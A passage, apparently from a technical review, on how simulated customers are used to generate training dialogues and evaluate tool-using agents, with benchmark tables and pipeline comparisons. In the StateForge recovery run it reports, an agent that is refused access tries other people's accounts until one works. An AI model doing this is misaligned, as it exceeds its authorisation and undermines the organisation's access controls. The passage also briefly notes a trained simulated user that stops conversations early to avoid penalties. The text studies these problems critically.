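The agenda halved the most common error in the table and reduced false confirmation, but it was barely better than private reasoning at preventing made-up details. This makes sense because the stack tracks what the user still has to say, but a language model still writes the sentences.

Training improved factual accuracy more clearly. After reinforcement learning, a simulated user with 8 billion parameters avoided all four factual errors in 95.6% of dialogues, compared with at most 90.2% for versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. Its combined score for behaviour on the shop tasks was 85.8, compared with 73.1 for an untrained 235-billion-parameter model using the *τ²-Bench* prompt.

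These figures depend on the judge. Human annotators agreed well with Qwen3-235B, the judge in the main experiments, about which details were made up. Their agreement was 0.81 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.53 when GPT-5.4 was the judge, given the same instructions. Strong models can disagree about whether a customer's remark is an invention or a reasonable inference.

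### Why the error rates can't be ranked

A further audit comes from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), in which agents serve simulated bank customers. Two annotators with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations and found critical errors by the user in four. Critical errors here include made-up verification details, contradictory conditions and a change of goal. It would be easy to line up all the results and declare a winner, but they measure different things:

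| Simulated user | What counts as an error | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, full prompt | an invented fact | conversation | 7.0% |
| *τ²-Bench*, airline | an invented or misstated detail | conversation | 15% |
| Zheng and colleagues, agenda | a made-up detail, according to a judge model | conversation | 11.5% |
| *MultiVerse* | any violation of the guidelines | conversation with a reply | 3% |
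| *τ-Knowledge* | an error that can make the task fail | conversation | 2.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | a reply that a person wouldn't give | reply | 1.3% |

The unit alone can change the picture. If each reply has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of at least one wrong reply in a conversation with k replies is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Chen and colleagues reviewed about one reply per task, so the error rates per reply and per conversation are nearly the same. At that rate, a customer would have about a 12% chance of making at least one error in ten replies, which is close to the rate for the agenda.

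Severity matters as much, because *τ-Knowledge* counts only critical errors, while most of the invented facts in *τ²-Bench* were not critical. Counting only critical errors in *τ²-Bench* would have lowered the airline domain's overall error rate from 47% to 13%.

The audits also differ in how often the simulated user is put in a position to invent facts. In 584 of Lu and colleagues' 1,032 scenarios, the first message contains everything the agent needs, so the user often has little more to say. *MultiVerse* has a stricter test in this respect because it excludes conversations in which the agent never consulted the user. The same simulated user will invent more facts when an agent asks irrelevant questions than when it asks only for what it needs.

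A fair comparison would test each simulated user on the same tasks with the same agent, and have the same people judge every reply by one definition of an invented fact. Zheng and colleagues come closest, since they keep the tasks, the agent and the judge the same. However, they compare their own design with simpler ones and don't include the question-and-answer users of *MultiVerse* or Chen and colleagues.

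### When "I don't know" makes a task impossible

The surest way to keep a simulated user from inventing facts is to have it refuse every question. Chen and colleagues tried this with the GPT-5.5 agent, which then completed only 12.8% of the tasks. With the normal user, the agent scored 41.8%, even though that score also required it to ask the right questions. When the agent had all the user's information from the start, it completed 78.1%.

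Training a simulated user not to invent facts can also make it end conversations too early. The user that Zheng and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning made fewer factual errors, but it passed the checks for pursuing its goals in 74.9% of dialogues, compared with 80.1% for a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. Its pass rate was lower mainly because it ended conversations early. Zheng and colleagues suspect that, because the audit scores each step separately, the user learned to stop before it could make a mistake.

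Even an honest user can make a task unsolvable if the record is incomplete. Suppose the jacket customer's account contains two jackets in size M, one black and one green, and the record doesn't mention a colour. The agent asks which one the customer wants to exchange. If the customer invents an answer, it will be wrong about half the time, but if the customer admits to not knowing, the agent can't tell which jacket to exchange.

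Let N be the set of facts that a correct solution needs, U the facts that the user can state, and D the facts that the agent can find with its tools. The task is solvable only if

N ⊆ U ∪ D,

which means that every necessary fact is available from at least one of the two sources. The colour of the right jacket is in neither set. The stricter the rule against invention, the more carefully the developer has to check this condition, because the user will no longer cover up gaps in the record.

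Chen and colleagues check each task with a program that solves it. Where an agent would consult the user, the program receives the stored answer, and its result must pass all the tests. This shows that the record and the tools together contain enough information to solve the task, and that the solution needs every stored answer. But the check bypasses the language model that plays the user, so it wouldn't detect a simulated user that evades the right question.

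Zheng and colleagues give a model the whole task and let it try once to reach the expected end state without a conversation. Another model then looks for ambiguities and missing information. This check requires no hand-written solution, but it can discard a sound task because the solver found it too hard, so keeping only the tasks that pass will skew the collection towards easier ones.

The most realistic check uses real conversations with the simulated user. In *MultiVerse*, 12 models attempted each of 396 tasks many times, and all but two tasks were solved at least once. However, about half of those tasks involve no questions to the user, and a lucky guess can make an impossible task look possible. In 18,000 attempts at tasks designed to require a question, agents succeeded 248 times without consulting the user, usually because a default choice matched the expected answer. An agent that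 picked the black jacket without asking could pass in the same way, but a reference program would expose the gap because it could not get a colour from the record.

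## Turning simulated conversations into training data

To train an agent on simulated conversations, developers need thousands of them. They usually start with a solvable task whose correct outcome is known, and write it up as a record that only the simulated user can see. A strong agent then talks to that user, and software discards the conversations that fail to reach the correct outcome. Developers then train a smaller model on the agent's turns in the remaining conversations. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline, built at Salesforce using the shop and airline from τ-bench.

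### A blueprint before the conversation

Prabhakar and colleagues write the task separately from the conversation because an early mistake in a long generated dialogue can ruin the rest. Each task begins as a blueprint containing an instruction for the simulated user, the correct changes to the database, and any facts the agent must tell the customer. In the jacket example, the instruction would be the paragraph about Ana Ruiz, and the correct change would be a return with a refund to the gift card.

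To vary the tasks, software maps which functions can use each other's results, then follows a random path through the map. A language model writes a task around the functions on that path, using sample orders, shop rules and a persona. The path concentrates on functions that change the database. The agent can find the jacket order with whatever lookups it chooses.

Code runs the planned changes and tests them against the shop's rules, which the team had translated into Python. A committee of language models then votes on four questions:

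- Do the changes carry out the instruction?
- Is the instruction complete?
- Will the customer get the information they want?
- Is the scenario plausible and not trivial?

If a blueprint fails, the model that wrote it gets a summary of the objections and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of blueprints passed, compared with 28% without it.

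The team makes longer tasks by joining approved blueprints that share a persona. The software repeats the rule tests on the combined changes because two requests that are sensible on their own, such as returning an order and cancelling it, can conflict.

### From conversation to training examples

GPT-4o plays the agent. The simulated user receives the blueprint's instruction and the six τ-bench rules, almost word for word. To keep the simulated user faithful to the instruction, a model drafts four versions of each customer message, scores them from 0 to 10 and sends the best one. In five trials on the shop tasks, this reduced the variance in GPT-4o's results from 11.1 to 2.6 and raised its average success rate from 62.8% to 67.0%.

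Some of that increase may come from a more forthcoming customer. The scoring prompt gives full marks to a message with correct order or personal details and lower marks to a reply such as "I don't remember". It therefore conflicts with the release rule and could penalise the jacket customer for admitting that she doesn't have the order number.

After each conversation, software checked the database and the facts the agent gave the customer. About 67% of conversations passed. The team attempted each task up to three times and kept every distinct successful conversation. The conversations averaged six customer messages and seven tool calls.

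The software then cuts each conversation at every agent response, so one conversation yields many training examples. In the gradual jacket conversation, the first example contains the customer's "Hello, I'd like to exchange a jacket", and the model learns to produce the question that follows, whereas the full-disclosure conversation has no such example.

Prabhakar and colleagues trained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on these conversations and on other tool-use data. The largest solved 56.2% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 52.9% for GPT-4o. A student model can outperform its teacher because it is trained only on the teacher's successful runs. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a widely used test of function calling, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 75.1% and GPT-4o scored 41%.

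The conversations alone probably don't explain the BFCL result. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on just the published conversations. Its τ-bench score rose from 20.2% to 33.9%, but its BFCL multi-turn score fell from 6.9% to 3.0%. The conversations came from the same shop and airline as the τ-bench tasks, and all involved a simulated user. Song and colleagues found that the model tended to talk to the user before using its tools, which didn't suit BFCL.

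The choice of tasks also matters. *WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026) uses much the same pipeline, but its requests take more research. Instead of naming a flight, a customer might ask for the fastest one from either of two New York airports on either of two days. The agent then needs nine lookups before it can book, instead of two. Qwen3-4B solved 68.0% of the *τ²-Bench* shop and airline tasks after training on 2,000 WRIT conversations, compared with 40.9% after training on 2,000 from APIGen-MT.

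WRIT also gives the simulated user a script for its behaviour, such as disclosing information progressively, correcting a mistake, hesitating before agreeing or pressing the agent to break a rule. Without the scripts, the trained model's airline score fell from 61.0% to 49.5%, while its shop score barely changed. Gu and colleagues think the scripts mainly help agents follow the rules under pressure. Since the experiment removed all the scripts together, it can't show how much progressive disclosure contributed.

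### Running one task with and without a conversation

EnvScaler allows a more direct comparison of full and gradual disclosure. Language models wrote 266 candidate environments. A testing model sent each one 100 valid and invalid function calls, and a second model judged whether the code behaved correctly. The team kept the 191 environments with a pass rate of at least 85%. These include a messaging app and have an average of about 19 functions each.

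For each environment, a model filled the database, wrote tasks to fit the data and turned each task into a checklist. Code checked every item against the final database, and the score was the share of items that passed. The process produced about 7,000 scenarios and cost roughly $1 per environment and 6 cents per scenario.

Each scenario can run in either of two ways. With full disclosure, the agent works alone and decides when it has finished. With gradual disclosure, a simulated user gives out subtasks and details as the agent asks for them, and decides when to stop. Song and colleagues ran 50 scenarios both ways with models that they had not yet trained:

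| Model | Full disclosure: score | Steps | Gradual disclosure: score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no private reasoning | 37.5 | 21.4 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 13.0 | 55.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 13.7 | 58.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.1 | 16.8 | 63.1 | 25.4 |

The average run grew from about 15 steps to more than 25. Messages to the user count as steps, so the longer runs don't necessarily contain more tool use.

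With gradual disclosure, three of the four models scored the same or higher, with the weakest gaining almost nine points, and only the strongest scored lower. In sharded simulation, by contrast, every model's average score fell.

The simulated user may be doing some of the agent's planning. It divides up the work by handing over one subtask at a time, and its prompt includes an instruction to make sure no subtask gets skipped. If an agent working alone forgets the last of five changes, the run ends without it, but a simulated user can still ask for it. Weak planners stand to gain the most from this help. Qwen3-30B may need it less, and it can still lose points when the user leaves something out.

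The tasks may also suit gradual delivery because each new piece of information usually leaves the earlier work correct, as in Laban and Hayashi's translation task. The database also preserves finished work, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it from the conversation. Song and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, and with only 50 scenarios, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

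### What each format teaches

Song and colleagues then used Qwen3-30B as the teacher in 140 of the environments. They collected about 9,000 trajectories across the two formats and trained Qwen3-8B on the full-disclosure trajectories, the gradual ones or both. They tested the results on the four multi-turn parts of BFCL, which have 200 tasks each:

| Training data | Complete requests | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context | Overall |
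|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 33.5 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 28.88 |
| Full disclosure | 49.5 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 37.5 | 35.75 |
| Gradual disclosure | 45.5 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 35.50 |
| Both | 47.0 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 38.5 | 37.00 |

In the missing-parameter tasks, the agent has to get a necessary detail from the user. Full-disclosure training barely improved scores on these tasks, although it greatly improved them on complete requests. Gradual disclosure added 8.5 points on missing parameters but improved complete requests less than full disclosure did. Neither format helped with missing functions, and Song and colleagues point out that their data had no examples of that problem.

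The seven-point difference between the formats on missing parameters is 14 tasks out of 200. This difference is consistent with what the two kinds of data contain, so it is reasonable evidence that agents learn to ask from conversations in which asking was necessary. The case for mixing the formats is weaker. The mixture beats full disclosure by only 10 tasks out of 800 overall, and some of that lead may come from having more data, since the mixture contains all the trajectories from both formats.

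Another way to give an agent practice with incomplete requests is to word the requests more vaguely. *ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this, for example, by replacing an exact identifier with a reference to something earlier. Models trained on 250 trajectories with the reworded requests scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher on BFCL's missing-parameter tasks than models trained on 250 with the original requests. That is a gain of at most three tasks, so rewording alone had little measurable effect.

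### What gets lost when only successes remain

Discarding failed runs keeps many bad examples out of the training data, including runs in which the simulated user's mistake made success impossible. But it also changes the mix of tasks and users. If a developer starts with nₖ runs of kind k and a share pₖ of them succeed, that kind's share of the training data is

nₖpₖ / Σⱼ nⱼpⱼ.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 runs, divided equally between easy and hard tasks and between users who reveal everything early and users who hold back. The success rates here are invented for illustration:

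| Task and user | Runs | Success rate | Runs kept | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, reveals early | 250 | 90% | 225 | 37.5% |
| Easy, holds back | 250 | 80% | 200 | 33.3% |
| Hard, reveals early | 250 | 50% | 125 | 20.8% |
| Hard, holds back | 250 | 20% | 50 | 8.3% |

Hard tasks with a reticent user made up a quarter of the original runs but only a twelfth of the training data, so the model will train on few of the conversations where careful questions matter most.

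If the developer tries each task three times and keeps every success, each group grows by the same factor and the imbalance remains. Keeping only one success per task would reduce it. A task with a 20% success rate has a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts, so the last group's share would rise to about 15%. Prabhakar and colleagues keep all the distinct successes. They acknowledge that the failures they discard could be useful, for instance as contrasting examples in training.

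The filter also can't distinguish a conversation in which the agent had to find out what it needed from one in which the simulated user volunteered it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) compares seven models as simulated users while keeping the agent the same. Among successful runs, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user revealed too much.

Selection can begin before the conversation. *LOGIGEN* fills the database so that customers start close to a limit, where a rule is likely to block their requests. It criticises pipelines that start from successful sequences of function calls and invent a request to match, because the resulting data has few cases in which a rule blocks the customer's request and the agent must negotiate or find another solution.

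A developer can also filter less strictly. Song and colleagues removed trajectories with invalid formatting and tasks that a model judged impossible, but they didn't require a perfect final state. This should keep more of the difficult conversations, though the student is also trained on some of the teacher's mistakes.

### The simulated user inside the training loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent talks to the simulated user during training, so its choices affect what the user tells it. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as the first to include a simulated user in the reinforcement learning loop for tool-using agents.

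The model first learned the basics from about 2,000 recorded trajectories. It then practised on 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the customer and a limit of 30 turns. It attempted each task eight times per pass through the data, and there were 25 passes, which comes to about 33,000 conversations. An attempt earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the training signal was

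Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

A positive value makes the agent's choices in that attempt more likely, and a negative value makes them less likely. As in supervised fine-tuning, the model isn't trained to produce the customer's words or the tool results. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task, so this method also fails to train the agent on tasks it can't yet solve.

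Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because they found the requirement interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could therefore earn the full reward without giving the customer a price the task called for.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 47.6% to 72.6% on the τ-bench shop tasks and from 18.5% to 46.5% on the airline tasks. But the training data covered 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as in the benchmark's test set, so the model was probably trained on the test tasks. Its gains on other benchmarks are better evidence of improvement. It rose from 72.5% to 82.5% on ACEBench Agent and from 19.6% to 28.4% on BFCL multi-turn, although most of the BFCL gain came from the recorded trajectories.

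The phone-support tasks in *τ²-Bench* give a more interesting result, because neither Zhao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used them for training. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on conversations with users, but their reinforcement learning used only tool calls. The models solved these shares of the tasks:

| Model | Untrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
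|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL, 8B | 19.1% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| MUA-RL, 14B | 29.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% |
| MUA-RL, 32B | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVFACTORY, 1.7B | 22.8% | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| ENVFACTORY, 4B | 13.2% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| ENVFACTORY, 8B | 21.9% | 12.3% | 13.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning made all six models worse at guiding a customer through a repair. Reinforcement learning helped all six, but only the models that practised with a simulated user ended up better than they started. This practice may have taught them to adapt to what a customer does instead of copying a familiar pattern. The two projects used different tasks and rewards, so the simulated user may not fully explain the difference in results.

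### Learning the user's habits

An agent that holds thousands of conversations with one simulated user can learn that user's habits along with the task. If the user always answers every part of a five-part question, the agent may learn to send the jacket customer a questionnaire asking for name, postcode, size, order number and refund preference. This earns a high reward in training, but a real customer might answer two questions and ignore the rest.

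The choice of simulated user also changes what the agent practises. On 374 tasks that all seven users in *UserProxyBench* completed, switching the user changed the agent's average number of turns by 26% and its number of questions by 25%. *UserProxyBench* did not train agents with the different users, so it doesn't show how much of this difference an agent would learn.

Developers usually keep the simulated user fixed during training, so that a change in reward reflects a change in the agent. This takes some care when the user runs on a commercial service, where a model update could change the user's behaviour between experiments. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* first trains its agents on the published MUA-RL trajectories, then against a user simulated by a DeepSeek model. All the reported runs with that model used the version available before an update on July 31,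 2026.

### Paying for the user's mistakes

The agent can also lose reward because the simulated user made a mistake. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the jacket task and asks the right questions every time, but in one attempt the customer forgets about the gift card. Seven attempts earn 1 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Training then discourages every choice in the failed attempt, including the good questions.

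One spoiled attempt in eight is a realistic rate, close to the critical user error rates of 12% and 13% that *τ²-Bench* found in its shop and airline tasks. Such errors would mostly just slow learning if they affected good and bad attempts equally, but they become more likely as the agent asks more questions, because each reply is another chance for a wrong answer. If each reply has a 2% chance of a fatal error, five questions carry a risk of almost 10%. An agent could therefore learn to ask fewer questions, even when its questions are sensible.

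*Not Every User Says It All* tests a related problem by losing part of what the customer says. Software replaces each sentence of a reply with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability, and the simulated user doesn't know what the agent missed. The test covers the *τ²-Bench* shop and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. Qwen3.5-4B had these success rates:

| Training | Shop, full replies | Shop, 40% masked | Bookings, full replies | Bookings, 40% masked |
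|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| With full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| With 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with masked replies did not prepare the agent for them any better than training with full replies did. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a masked reply, but it changed their success rates by less than two points. They still had trouble recognising which details were missing.

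Part of the difficulty is that standard training gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. A useful question about the missing size gets the same signal as a pointless repeat of a failed search. To separate them, *Not Every User Says It All* has the agent write a private note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. Software uses the notes to find turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, and compares how those attempts ended. A turn then receives

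A(turn) = A(attempt) + A(step),

where A(step) is positive if the attempt did better from that point than the others in the group. If the size has already been lost in all of them, the comparison no longer penalises the agent for the loss and only judges what it did next.

With 40% of sentences masked in both training and testing, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's success rate on bookings from 72.0% to 76.8%. The result needs repeating, because the gain is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between three runs of one training set-up in the same work. The model also had a short supervised stage that the standard version lacked. That stage alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since a model that started with the same stage and used the turn-by-turn credit from *UserRL* (2025) reached only 57.9%.

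The simulated user can also supply this finer feedback. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual agent responses. The notes guide training, but the agent sees only the public conversation while it talks to the user. If a customer thinks "I already gave my postcode", that thought can count against the agent's repeated question rather than the whole conversation.

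## Releasing subtasks in sequence to make longer training dialogues

Sharded simulation splits one request into fragments, but a simulated user can also hold back whole requests. For example, the jacket customer might wait until the refund is settled before asking the agent to cancel a separate order for a lamp. Either the model playing the user or code that inspects the database can decide when the next request appears.

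### A goal in place of a question

In *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, Cho, Jeong and Park of the company Upstage first built a simpler pipeline. A language model invented tools for a domain and wrote questions that needed them, and GPT-OSS-120b worked out the answers. Each question contained the whole task, so the agent tended to finish it with almost no conversation. Cho and colleagues call this an "efficiency trap".

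They then had the model write a declarative description of what the user ultimately wants. For the jacket customer, it might read: "The user wants to return a jacket for a refund to a gift card and cancel an order for a lamp." The agent never sees this text. A simulated user reads it and turns it into requests, following these rules:

- Start with the first or most essential subtask.
- Ask for one or two subtasks per turn, and combine them only where a person naturally would.
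- Check the agent's earlier messages to see which subtasks remain.
- If it's unclear whether the agent has met the goal, ask.
- Mark the task as complete only when every subtask is done.

After that, the pipeline can add another goal to the same conversation, either as a follow-up to a tool result or on a separate matter in the same domain.

The model that writes the description may have access to only part of the database. Its instructions encourage it to present an uncertain fact as something to look up. For example, the description would have the customer find out whether size L is in stock instead of stating that it is.

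At first, a language model also made up the tool results. The final version runs real database queries, many of them on databases from Spider, a public collection. Changes last for the rest of the conversation, so once the agent has cancelled the lamp, later queries show it as cancelled. The simulated user reacts to the tool results as well as to the agent's messages, which helps it choose a sensible next request but lets it see more than a simulated customer usually can.

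### Where the extra turns came from

Cho and colleagues report longer conversations with the simulated user. Many of their tools came from Nemotron, a public training dataset, and others from *τ²-Bench*. Dividing the average number of turns by the average number of tasks gives a rough length per task:

| Training conversations | Turns | Tasks | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made questions, Nemotron tools | 12.84 | 1.63 | 7.9 |
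| Simulated user, Nemotron tools | 21.79 | 2.48 | 8.8 |
| Simulated user, *τ²-Bench* tools | 36.16 | 3.02 | 12.0 |
| Simulated user, *τ²-Bench* tools, real execution | 17.15 | 1.60 | 10.7 |
| Simulated user, database queries, real execution | 30.85 | 1.86 | 16.6 |

A "turn" here can be a user message, an agent message, a tool call, or a tool result, so 21.79 turns contain far fewer than 22 exchanges with the customer. With the Nemotron tools, conversations grew by 70% and the number of tasks in each grew by 52%, so the length per task rose by only about 12%. Most of the extra length came from putting more tasks into one conversation, not from spreading each task over more turns.

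The longer conversations took more time to produce. On 32 GPUs, a sample took an average of 0.64 seconds with ready-made questions and 4.11 seconds with the simulated user. At those rates, 100,000 samples would take about 18 hours and nearly five days, respectively.

### Gains in phone support

To see what each change contributed, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on data from successive versions of the pipeline and tested them on the phone-support tasks in *τ²-Bench*:

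| Training data | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 22.8% |
| Ready-made questions | 24.5% | 26.3% |
| Simulated user, made-up tool results | 30.7% | 34.2% |
| Simulated user, executed tools | 35.1% | 40.4% |

The last three rows come from the ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a method with parts added or removed. The finished models score slightly higher in the main results, at 36.8% and 42.1%, but the ablation's figures are the right ones for comparing its rows.

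*τ²-Bench* has 114 phone-support tasks, sampled from 2,285 possible combinations of faults, so each solved task adds 0.88 percentage points to the score. Adding the simulated user raised the number of tasks the 4B model solved by seven, and adding executed tools raised it by another five. Each model attempted each task only once, so luck could explain part of either gain, but both models improved at both steps.

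A bigger problem is that the ready-made questions used only Nemotron tools, while the conversations with a simulated user also drew on tasks and databases from *τ²-Bench* itself. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the benchmark. Existing data also did about as well as the version with made-up tool results. After training on the APIGen-MT conversations of Prabhakar and colleagues, the 4B model scored the same 30.7%, and the 30B model scored 33.3%. Only the version with executed tools clearly beat the APIGen-MT data overall, and it did slightly worse on the shop tasks with both models.

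### When the simulated user loses its place

A simulated user that releases its own subtasks has to remember which ones are done. Teja, Talur and colleagues tested how well models do this in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026). They wrote 500 travel plans, with instructions averaging 929 words. A plan might tell the simulated user to book a hotel, then a train, then a restaurant for a time that depends on when the train arrives. If every train booking fails, the user should ask for a taxi. A script decides which bookings succeed, and the agent rarely makes mistakes, so almost every departure from the plan comes from the simulated user.

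With an ordinary prompt, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 followed 72.6% of the plans exactly. In the rest, it skipped options, turned to a fallback too early or took tasks out of order, and it almost always ended the conversation too soon. The success rate rose to 93.2% when the model had to write down, before each message, the current task, what it had tried, the result of each attempt and what to do next.

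That record had to include the outcome of each attempt. A version that listed only the options tried and the options left scored 35.0%, because the simulated user would book a taxi and then keep asking for the remaining car models. Keeping the full record also requires a capable model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the full record lowered the success rate from 25.2% to 16.8%.

A terse agent can also make the simulated user less reliable. Without the record, the same simulated user completed 62.8% of the plans when the agent reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the agent repeated the details of each attempt.

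These plans are stricter than the Upstage descriptions, which don't prescribe an exact order of attempts. The Upstage user should therefore make fewer mistakes, but it can still overlook a subtask or stop early.

### Waiting for the database to match

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, leave the timing to code. They define each task by its target state change, which is everything that should be different in the database at the end. To find it, they run a planned series of tool calls from the starting state S₀, record the state S_g that results, and take the difference:

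Δ = Diff(S₀, S_g).

As with other final-state checks, the agent's route to those changes doesn't matter.

For a staged conversation, a controller splits the task description into K requests and gives each stage a cumulative target:

Δ⁽¹⁾ ⊊ Δ⁽²⁾ ⊊ … ⊊ Δ⁽ᴷ⁾ = Δ.

The symbol ⊊ means that each target contains all the changes in the one before it and at least one more. After every action by the agent, the controller compares the current state S with the starting state. It reveals request k + 1 only if

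Diff(S₀, S) ≡ Δ⁽ᵏ⁾,

which requires every change in the current target and no others. The comparison ignores differences that don't matter, such as the order of a list.

Suppose the jacket customer first wants a refund to a gift card and then wants to cancel the lamp. The target for stage 1 has two changes: the jacket order becomes "return requested" and the refund goes to the gift card. The target for stage 2 adds the cancelled lamp. If the shop's tools allow the agent to correct a refund method, a run could go like this:

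| Agent's action | Changes since the start | Controller's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the orders | none | keeps the lamp request hidden |
| Requests the return, with a refund to the credit card | return requested; refund to credit card | keeps it hidden, because one value is wrong |
| Corrects the refund method | return requested; refund to gift card | reveals the lamp request |
| Cancels the lamp | the same two, plus lamp cancelled | accepts the final state |

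If the agent had also changed the customer's address while correcting the refund, the lamp request would have stayed hidden until the agent changed the address back.

Other designs are more lenient. In *ToolTurns*, the next request comes once the agent declares the current one finished, whether or not the work is correct. Xu and colleagues write each request to fit the current state of the database and the conversation so far.

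The strict rule ensures that every new request starts from a correct database, but it excludes some useful situations. Each stage has to be reachable from the one before. For example, the keyboard and thermostat exchanges couldn't be separate stages, because the shop allows only one exchange per order. An agent trained on these staged conversations also never learns from a later request that it made a mistake in finished work. And it can tell from each new request that its earlier work was correct, though real customers often can't judge that.

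### The hotel audit

Fei and colleagues print parts of a staged conversation in which an agent audits the records of a hotel-booking service. The user first asks for one customer's search history. Much later, the agent asks which reviews it should mark as helpful and on whose behalf. The user lists six reviews and tells it to leave two moderation flags in place.

The agent casts the six votes, and each review's count rises by one. It checks one of the counts and reports back. The user waits for this report before asking the agent to cancel any pending bookings that are suitable for cleanup. The agent inspects two bookings, finds that both are pending and have no payment attached, and cancels them. At the end, the six votes are still there, both bookings are cancelled and the flags haven't changed.

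Under the release rule, a missing vote or a deleted flag would have held back the bookings request. The opening request only reads data, so it can't form a stage with its own target. Reading and clarification have to happen inside a stage. The agent also had to ask for the review numbers, so a staged conversation can withhold details as well as later requests.

In the full-disclosure version of the audit, the agent must also remove Wi-Fi from a hotel's list of amenities and then put it back. An agent that skipped both steps would leave the same list, so comparing the final states wouldn't reveal the omission unless the system also logged the changes.

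### Checking the description against the target

A wrong target could withhold a request from an agent that has done everything right. Fei and colleagues write the description after the planned calls have run, and then audit it against the target in both directions. Let A be the changes that the description asks for, and F the further changes that the system's rules make unavoidable. The task passes only if

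A ⊆ Δ and Δ ⊆ A ∪ F.

The first condition prevents the target from leaving out a change the description asks for. If the description mentions cancelling the lamp but the target doesn't include it, an agent that cancels the lamp will fail for making an extra change. The second condition prevents the target from including a change the agent has no reason to make. If the planned calls also updated the customer's address and the description leaves that out, an agent that does exactly what the customer asks will fail. The description doesn't need to mention that the lamp's stock count rises by one, provided the shop's rules always return a cancelled item to stock.

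The audit also checks that each phrase in the description refers to only one object and that the agent can get the information it needs. Fei and colleagues reject or rebuild tasks that fail. Even so, they note that the check on an agent's work is only as reliable as the target and description it is based on.

### What the staged conversations added

The finished collection has 1,697 tasks in 544 environments, with an average of 69 tool calls per task. Fei and colleagues ran the tasks with full disclosure, in stages, and in a recovery format, where the agent knows the whole task from the start but the controller disrupts the environment during the run. For each task and format, the team kept the most efficient conversation that ended in exactly the right state. They then cut these conversations at each agent turn to produce 34,782 training examples, split equally among the three formats.

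The printed recovery run shows a weakness of judging a run only by its final state. The controller removes administrator rights from the account the agent is about to use. The agent is refused, tries a moderator's account, is refused again, and succeeds with another administrator's account. In a real company, trying other people's accounts until one works would be a security problem. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that a matching final state doesn't show that an action was authorised.

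They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on different mixtures. Besides the three domains of *τ²-Bench*, they tested it on DeepPlanning Shopping, where an agent has to fill a cart within product, discount and budget limits:

| Training data | Airline | Shop | Phone support | Average of the three | Correct carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 77.2 | 100.0 | 84.40 | 35.83 |
| Full disclosure | 72.0 | 78.6 | 90.0 | 80.20 | 40.83 |
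| Full disclosure and staged | 82.0 | 76.3 | 96.5 | 84.93 | 43.33 |
| Full disclosure, staged and recovery | 78.0 | 78.9 | 99.1 | 85.33 | 42.50 |

Adding staged conversations to the full-disclosure ones raised the average by 4.73 points and the share of correct carts by 2.5 points. Fei and colleagues conclude that agents learn something from staged conversations that they don't learn from complete descriptions.

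The experiment can't fully separate the effect of staging from the effect of more data, because the staged conversations were added to the full-disclosure ones. No model was trained on staged conversations alone, or on an equal number of extra full-disclosure ones. More data could plausibly explain the result for the carts, since full-disclosure data had already raised that score and more of it might have raised it further. It is a weaker explanation for the conversational tasks, where full-disclosure data had hurt performance.

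The mixture with staged conversations scored only 0.53 points higher than the untrained model on the conversational tasks. The airline score rose by six points, or three of its 50 tasks, and the other two scores fell. In this experiment, the main effect of staged conversations was to reverse the drop caused by the full-disclosure data.

The untrained model already scored 100% on the phone support tasks, so training could not raise its score there. Cho and colleagues trained an older Qwen3 model of the same size, which started at 21.1% on those tasks. Their gains may not carry over to newer models.

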